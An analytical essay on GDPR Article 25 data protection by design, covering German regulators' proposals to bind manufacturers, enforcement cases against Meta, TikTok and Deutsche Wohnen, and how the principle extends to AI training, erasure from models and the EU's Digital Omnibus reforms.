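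The DSK argues that the principles in Article 25 are in substance aimed at manufacturers, although the law binds only those who use their products. Binding manufacturers directly would place responsibility where the basic design decisions are made and ease the burden on small businesses in particular. Manufacturers would issue declarations of conformity, which controllers could use to demonstrate their own compliance. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check*, a resolution of 10 March 2026, adds that manufacturers should supply standardised information for impact assessments and records of processing, which controllers would only have to adapt to their own situation. The DSK also wants to extend the duty on default settings to processors.

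The DSK says that users of a product should no longer bear the liability *alone*, so the manufacturer's duty would exist alongside the controller's. This is compatible with Hansen's rule against transferring responsibility.

The DSK takes as its model the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024 and will mostly apply from December 2027. The Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to software. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, ship products in a secure default configuration, deal with vulnerabilities during a support period and declare conformity before they sell. Products must also process only the data necessary for their intended purpose. A camera maker will therefore have a direct duty to secure its camera, while the shop that installs it will remain responsible for most other data protection questions under the GDPR.

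In December 2025 the DSK said its proposal would create no considerable extra duties, because most of them already follow from the Cyber Resilience Act. That is hard to reconcile with its demand three months later that manufacturers comply with all the principles in Article 5(1). Security and data minimisation overlap with the Act, but lawfulness and purpose limitation depend largely on what the buyer does. A manufacturer can provide automatic deletion and privacy masks, but it cannot know whether a particular shop has a legal basis for filming. The DSK's resolutions do not set out how a manufacturer would fulfil these principles, and it would be more realistic to require only that manufacturers make compliance possible.

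### Obstacles to enforcement

Until the law changes, the authorities have to work through controllers. In her Gothenburg lecture, Hansen said that complaints address only the visible part of the processing. A customer may notice an unwanted email but not the database that combined her purchases with her location. Some systems cannot be audited, and Hansen asked what this means for ending an investigation. Others change while the authority is examining them. Unless a controller has consulted the authority beforehand, every investigation comes after the fact, which is a particular problem for a provision about early design.

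The ULD's figures for 2025 support her concern about complaints. The office received 2,276 complaints, almost 40% more than in 2024, and 775 reports of data breaches. It began only two investigations without a prior complaint, compared with 22 the year before. It issued five fines totalling just over €280,000 and no orders to change or restrict processing. The figures do not prove that complaints displaced other investigations, but an office of 37 people has limited time for both. In its March resolution, the DSK asks for more freedom to decide whether and how to pursue complaints that raise no fundamental issue. This could free staff for structural investigations, but some people could lose the right to an answer that they have now.

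Hansen also said that large companies in particular challenge decisions in court, which slows compliance and demotivates the companies that could serve as role models. She called for faster court decisions and international enforcement. Private claims might add pressure. On one slide, she multiplies €2,500 in damages by the 33,200 people affected by a data breach, for a total of €83 million. On another, she cites the privacy organisation noyb's campaign against cookie banners as an example of using software to bring structural complaints.

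### The Facebook fan page case

Hansen's example of slow litigation is a case that began in 2011, under her predecessor. The ULD ordered the Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a training company, to deactivate its Facebook fan page. Facebook set cookies on visitors' devices and gave the academy anonymous visitor statistics, but neither Facebook nor the academy told visitors about this. The academy objected that it was not responsible for Facebook's processing, and the dispute led to six court decisions.

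| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Schleswig Administrative Court | Annulled the ULD's order |
| 2014 | Schleswig Higher Administrative Court | Rejected the ULD's appeal |
| 2016 | Federal Administrative Court | Referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice |
| 2018 | Court of Justice | Held the academy jointly responsible with Facebook |
| 2019 | Federal Administrative Court | Sent the case back to Schleswig for a new decision |
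| 2021 | Schleswig Higher Administrative Court | Upheld the ULD's order |

The courts had to decide whether an organisation is responsible for a design it cannot change, but they applied the law from before the GDPR and so did not interpret Article 25. The Court of Justice reasoned that the academy, by opening the page, had enabled Facebook to collect the data, and had influenced the statistics by choosing criteria for them. It added that joint responsibility need not be equal. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court accepted that the ULD could pursue the academy instead of Facebook, because Facebook's unwillingness to cooperate made action against it uncertain.

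The outcome supports Hansen's legal position but is poor evidence that pressure on controllers changes products. Facebook reacted to the 2018 judgment by adding terms about joint responsibility, while the ULD needed another three years to win a case about a single page. In 2022 Hansen asked whether a decision on facts from 2011 was still valid and how to apply it to the present. The question was justified, since in July 2025 the Cologne Administrative Court held at first instance that the federal government's press office was not jointly responsible with Meta, Facebook's owner, for the government's own fan page.

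### What authorities have decided under Article 25

The enforcement record is stronger than Bygrave's prediction suggested. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 decisions by European authorities that mentioned Article 25. They analysed 82 of them, along with 10 court rulings, using documents published before March 2023. Because they picked the cases they considered most important, the study cannot show how often authorities enforce the article or how often they succeed.

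Authorities disagree about when a breach of Article 25 occurs. Some have applied the article before any processing took place. Others hesitate if an incident was isolated or if nobody has yet violated a principle in Article 5. The second approach makes Article 25 much less useful, since the article was meant to prevent such violations. Most authorities were also reluctant to say which measure would have been appropriate or what role privacy-enhancing technologies should play. Controllers can therefore learn from these decisions what went wrong elsewhere, but often not which measures to use. In 2024, however, Hansen expected further decisions to clarify what controllers can and must do.

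A breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double if the authority also proves a breach of the principles in Article 5. In 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, fined Meta €405 million over children's Instagram accounts. New business accounts were public by default, and children who switched to one had to display their contact details until Instagram introduced an opt-out in 2019. Only €75 million of the total was for breaches of Article 25.

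Also in 2022, the same authority fined Meta €265 million over Facebook "scraping", solely for breaches of Article 25. Outsiders had used Facebook's search and contact-import tools to match telephone numbers with profiles on a massive scale. The authority found breaches of paragraphs 1 and 2, because Meta had not designed the tools to prevent this and its default settings let anybody find users by their number. German users also sued for damages. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can be enough for compensation, and doubted that the default setting satisfied data minimisation.

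In September 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million for its treatment of children's data in the second half of 2020. Children's accounts were public by default, which breached both paragraphs of Article 25. A "family pairing" function also let an adult link to a child's account without TikTok checking that the adult was a parent or guardian. The EDPB also required a finding on pop-ups that nudged children towards public settings, and based it on the fairness principle instead of Article 25(2). TikTok challenged the fine in the Irish courts and the EDPB's decision before the EU's General Court.

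Meta and TikTok design the services they run, so these fines were imposed on companies that could change the product. The fines do not show that Article 25 can influence a manufacturer that is separate from the controller.

Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, is closer to an ordinary controller. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined it €14.5 million because its archive kept tenants' personal data, such as salary statements, and had no means of deleting what was no longer needed. The authority relied on Article 25(1) and the principles in Article 5. The fine was not final when Hansen cited it in January 2024. The Berlin Regional Court had stopped the proceedings in 2021 because the authority had not attributed the breach to an individual manager. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority need not identify such a person but must show that the company acted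 intentionally or negligently. The following month, Berlin's higher court sent the case back to the regional court to examine the fine itself.

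## How Hansen extends the principle to AI

Deutsche Wohnen could in principle have replaced its archive with one that deletes old files. Replacing a system is much harder once many others depend on it. Hansen, Baur and Bieker (2025), in *Freiheit by Design in digitalen Infrastrukturen* ("Freedom by design in digital infrastructures"), argue that AI is becoming such a system and that society should influence its design while it still can.

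### AI as infrastructure

Their argument begins with the claim that there is no such thing as not designing ("Es gibt kein Nicht-Design"). Development teams constantly decide which defaults a system has and what its users can configure, even when nobody thinks through every consequence. Leaving a function out is also a design decision, even if nobody discussed it, as when a company offers a chatbot without a way to delete old conversations.

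Hansen, Baur and Bieker define infrastructure as networks of technology and organisation that reliably provide services other activities need, such as energy or communication. AI depends on cloud services, and more and more operators build their own applications on AI. A start-up that sells tax advice through another company's language model, for example, inherits that model's limits and errors. The harder it is for people to avoid an infrastructure, the more data its operators can collect and the more influence they gain. Hansen and her co-authors consider Microsoft and Amazon especially powerful in AI because both companies supply the computing infrastructure, collect data, train models and deal with customers.

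Changing infrastructure later is expensive. Tim Berners-Lee, a founder of the World Wide Web, defended the decision not to build more security into it at the start, on the grounds that he wanted a platform developers would find familiar and easy to use. Others had to add encryption between browsers and servers afterwards. In *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, guidance for Bavarian public bodies, Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026) similarly write that adding data protection to an existing AI system is usually difficult or impossible.

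Hansen, Baur and Bieker conclude that intervening in the design of AI infrastructure is still possible and necessary, but their examples complicate this. They note that proposals for trustworthy mobile communication had no real influence on the design of mobile networks, so good ideas are not enough if the companies building the network ignore them. The web, however, did eventually get encryption. Their argument shows that acting early is easier, but not that the opportunity will soon close.

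They also criticise the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, for looking mainly at single products. The Act deals with infrastructure indirectly at best, for instance through risk assessments. An authority might examine a recruitment tool and a credit-scoring tool separately and miss that both run on the same flawed model. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which many products build on. But those rules do not cover the cloud services that the models run on. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach more than 10% of Europe's 450 million consumers, but in spring 2025 the list of services subject to these duties did not include providers of large language models.

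### What freedom by design would involve

Hansen, Baur and Bieker define freedom as protection against unjustified power and its abuse. "Freedom by design" would require infrastructure to provide this protection, just as the GDPR requires data protection by design and the Cyber Resilience Act requires security by design. It is broader than Article 25 because it also covers harms that do not involve personal data, such as dependence on one supplier or the energy consumption of AI. Their proposals mostly concern law and markets.

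| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Customers depend on one supplier | Open interfaces, formats and protocols, so that customers can replace a component without disproportionate effort |
| Industry dominates the writing of technical standards | Reliable treatment of risks to fundamental rights, records of design decisions and better public access to the standards |
| Companies profit from delaying legal proceedings | Fewer levels of appeal in certain cases and a fast track at the EU's Court of Justice |
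| Unlawful business can pay | Confiscating profits that a company cannot show it earned lawfully, with funds for the people harmed |
| A few companies control connected markets | Breaking up monopolies, taking into account how their services depend on each other |
| Governments could misuse public infrastructure | Independent institutions, similar to public broadcasters, with a stronger role for civil society |

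The proposal on standards addresses a practical obstacle. Most participants in standards bodies come from industry, because the work is usually unpaid and involves international travel. Data protection authorities take part only in individual cases. The proposal on profits, which would reverse the burden of proof, is much less developed, and Hansen, Baur and Bieker say they know of no detailed plan for it.

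In July 2025 Hansen gave a lecture in Hamburg on why law by design can or cannot work. The invitation, the Gesellschaft Hamburger Juristen's *(Grund-)Recht by Design* (2025), raises the question of how a principle like "fundamental rights by design" could work, for example in developing AI systems. It also lists similar proposals, including "lawful access by design", which would build in access for the authorities. The same method can therefore serve surveillance as well as freedom, depending on who sets the requirements. Hansen, Baur and Bieker acknowledge a related limit, writing that technical infrastructure will not protect democracies.

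### One model from training data to operation

The DSK has described what data protection by design means for a single AI system. Its *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019) links measures to the phases of a system's life cycle. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025) sets out measures for manufacturers and developers, and applies the six protection goals and data minimisation to four phases. Both are joint positions, so they are not evidence of Hansen's personal views.

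Suppose a hospital wants to train a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. In the design phase, it has to define the purpose, identify a legal basis and ask whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough. If it needs personal data, it should prefer an algorithm that uses less of it and performs about as well. It should start with a small dataset and enlarge it only if necessary, although a dataset that is too small or one-sided can disadvantage some groups. Using the year of birth is better than using the full date of birth. The hospital also has to watch for proxies, such as a postcode that can indicate a patient's origin. If the law forbids it to use a characteristic, it may not infer that characteristic from harmless-looking data. If it has to inform patients, it must do so early enough for them to exercise their rights before training starts.

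In the development phase, the hospital removes any link to individuals that the model does not need. It states in advance how it expects each category of data to affect the predictions, and then checks whether it does. It keeps the training data separate from the data for validation and testing. Some models memorise records and reproduce them, so the hospital has to find out whether ordinary use or an attack could reveal any. One countermeasure is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. If several hospitals take part, federated learning lets them train a shared model while each keeps its own records.

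When the hospital introduces the model, its earlier choice of algorithm determines which data it has to distribute. A neural network runs without its training data, so the hospital should not pass them on. A k-nearest-neighbour model needs its training data because it compares each new case with the most similar stored cases. Installing such a model on every doctor's laptop would put patient records on every laptop, which a central web application would avoid. The hospital should also choose protective default settings and document which ones users can change.

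Once the model is in use, staff must be able to question its predictions. The system can hold a decision until a person releases it, require a minimum time for review, or show how uncertain a prediction is. Using patients' new data for further training is a change of purpose, which the hospital has to justify under the GDPR. If a category of data turns out to be unnecessary or discriminatory, the hospital may have to retrain the model without it and delete the old version.

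The DSK's guidance suits this hospital because the hospital both builds and uses the model. The guidance does not discuss building on another company's model or the legal questions raised by scraping training data from websites. Both topics are central to AI as infrastructure, so the guidance has much the same limitation that Hansen, Baur and Bieker criticise in the AI Act.

### Data minimisation and large models

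According to the DSK, data minimisation depends on the purpose, and developers may process only the personal data the model needs to perform as defined. The hospital can test whether a category of data is needed by leaving it out and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse. This test is much less useful for a general-purpose language model, because its purpose is so broad that almost any text might help. The developer can still filter out addresses and telephone numbers, but it can hardly show that each remaining mention of a person is necessary.

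Hansen, Baur and Bieker suggest choosing decentralised, specialised systems that take more effort to train, instead of large general models that companies developed with "questionable methods". A specialised system has a definite purpose, so a developer can judge what is necessary for it, but the system is less versatile. Guttenberg and colleagues list summarising long documents, drafting text, producing images and answering citizens' first enquiries as possible uses of AI in public administration. One general model could do most of these tasks for a town hall, which might otherwise need several specialised systems.

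Hansen, Baur and Bieker accept the expense and write that Europe must be willing to afford fair infrastructure. They also concede that products designed to comply with the law from the start have not necessarily had a market advantage. Public bodies could ask for specialised systems in their tenders, but a company free to choose will probably buy the cheaper and more versatile product.

### Erasing a person from a trained model

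Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. The hospital can easily delete a patient's record from its database, but a neural network has no separate entry for that patient. Training has spread the influence of each record across many parameters, the numerical values that determine the network's output.

The DSK nevertheless requires erasure from the model if it "contains" the information. The DSK generally assumes this when the information appeared both in the training data and in an output. The developer must then train a new model without the data or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove the data's influence. The developer must also show that nobody can tell from the model that the data were used in training. In the meantime, the developer must use filters to block the output, but these do not count as erasure.

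This standard is very demanding for large models. The DSK notes that training runs often take months, while the GDPR normally gives a controller one month to act on a request, extendable by two more. Retraining after every request is therefore unrealistic. The guidance sets no time limit for the filters, so a developer could collect requests until its next retraining, and a temporary filter could become permanent if the developer keeps postponing retraining. The required proof is also difficult, because a better test could later find traces of the data that today's test missed.

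The DSK's more practical advice is that, before training, developers should prefer a model they can retrain quickly, provided it performs well enough. Some models, such as support vector machines, retain a few of their training examples, so developers may be able to find and remove a person's data directly. This supports Hansen's general argument, because an early technical choice determines whether people can later use their rights.

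For high-risk systems, the DSK says that developers may have to use the state of science, such as machine unlearning, and not only the state of the art. This appears to conflict with Hansen's view that controllers need not use techniques that are not ready, but the two positions are compatible if the DSK is setting a condition for running the system. On that reading, developers do not have to make machine unlearning work, but a developer that cannot make a high risk acceptable without it may have to give up the system. Hansen's position on high risks leads to the same conclusion.

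### What deployers can still change

Many organisations use AI that another company trained, and the DSK points out that they can use only systems that the developers designed for lawful use. The manufacturer gap is somewhat smaller for AI than for cameras. A camera maker does not normally process its customers' recordings, but a company that trains a model on personal data is usually the controller for that training, so Article 25 binds it directly. The article still does not require the company to give later users the controls they need.

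Two other DSK documents are for these deployers. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) helps them choose AI applications and addresses manufacturers only indirectly. Later guidance covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents, often the deployer's own, before it answers. According to the DSK's press release on that guidance, deployers have to assess processing operations case by case and keep their measures up to date. Retrieval-augmented generation gives deployers some control, since they can correct or delete their own documents without changing the model, but they cannot remove what the model learned in training.

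Hansen, Baur and Bieker expect the AI Act to make it easier for deployers to get information. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, and deployers can use the results in their own assessments. The three authors do not consider this a sufficient substitute for duties on providers under the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that an amendment postponing deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July. The duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so this help for deployers will come later than planned.

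### The case for easing the rules

The amendment was one part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), that part concerned only the AI Act, while the other would change the GDPR and several data laws. The second part is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) describes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* how that position differs from the Commission's proposal.

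| Question | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data? | A narrower definition, which would take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR | The present definition, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
| Can companies train AI on personal data without consent? | Yes, if they have a legitimate interest | Yes, on the same basis |
| Must websites respect a tracking choice that people set once, for example in their browser? | Yes | No, but more types of cookie would need no consent |

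Supporters of reform say the present law is too uncertain. According to Cornelißen, many providers already rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training, but the legal position has been disputed, and a new article in the GDPR would settle it. The Frankfurt School (2026), a business school, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act pursue several goals at once, and that flaws in the EU's digital rules create uncertainty, hold back innovation and weaken European sovereignty. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, calls the GDPR unsuitable for small and medium-sized businesses and thinks the Omnibus does not go far enough.

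Some regulators agree with part of this. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“* that Moritz Hennemann, Germany's federal data protection commissioner since late September, welcomes the debate about the Omnibus and hopes it will remove the legal uncertainty over AI training.

Hansen, Baur and Bieker also want legal certainty, but through faster court decisions. They wrote before the Commission published its proposals, and rejected the general idea that Europe should copy other markets' weak regulation and concentration of power. Both sides appeal to sovereignty, but the Frankfurt School connects it with competitiveness, while Hansen and her co-authors connect it with the ability of people and institutions to change suppliers. Easier training rules would help large American companies as well as European start-ups, so they might not make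 Europe less dependent.

Other critics object to the proposals themselves. In *AI* (2026), noyb says that the Council's position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Bundesrat, the body representing Germany's state governments, strongly criticised the Commission's planned changes to Article 9 of the GDPR because new exceptions would allow companies to train models on especially sensitive data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Rudl does not suggest that Germany wanted stricter rules. Germany had asked for an impact assessment and more freedom to repeat cookie requests.

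For Article 25, the definition of personal data matters more than the legal basis for training. A rule on legitimate interest would settle only whether training is lawful, which Hansen treats as a precondition. Developers would still have to design for minimisation and erasure. The Commission's narrower definition would have removed that duty for any data it placed outside the GDPR. Developers could then have used pseudonymisation, the one technique Article 25 names, to avoid the article. The Council's version keeps the current definition.

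The Council would also keep people's right to object to training based on legitimate interest. An objection after training would face the same difficulties as a request for erasure, so the right would be most useful if developers had to announce their plans and wait before training, as the DSK recommends. The browser setting would also have suited Hansen's approach, because people could have made one choice for many websites. The DSK's reform proposal came three weeks after the Commission's and asked for direct duties on manufacturers, which the easier training rules would not impose.

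The European Parliament does not expect to adopt its position before February 2027. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the talks in Parliament paused after a dispute within the EPP, the largest group. Parliament must agree on a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and those negotiations could still change the rules on AI training.
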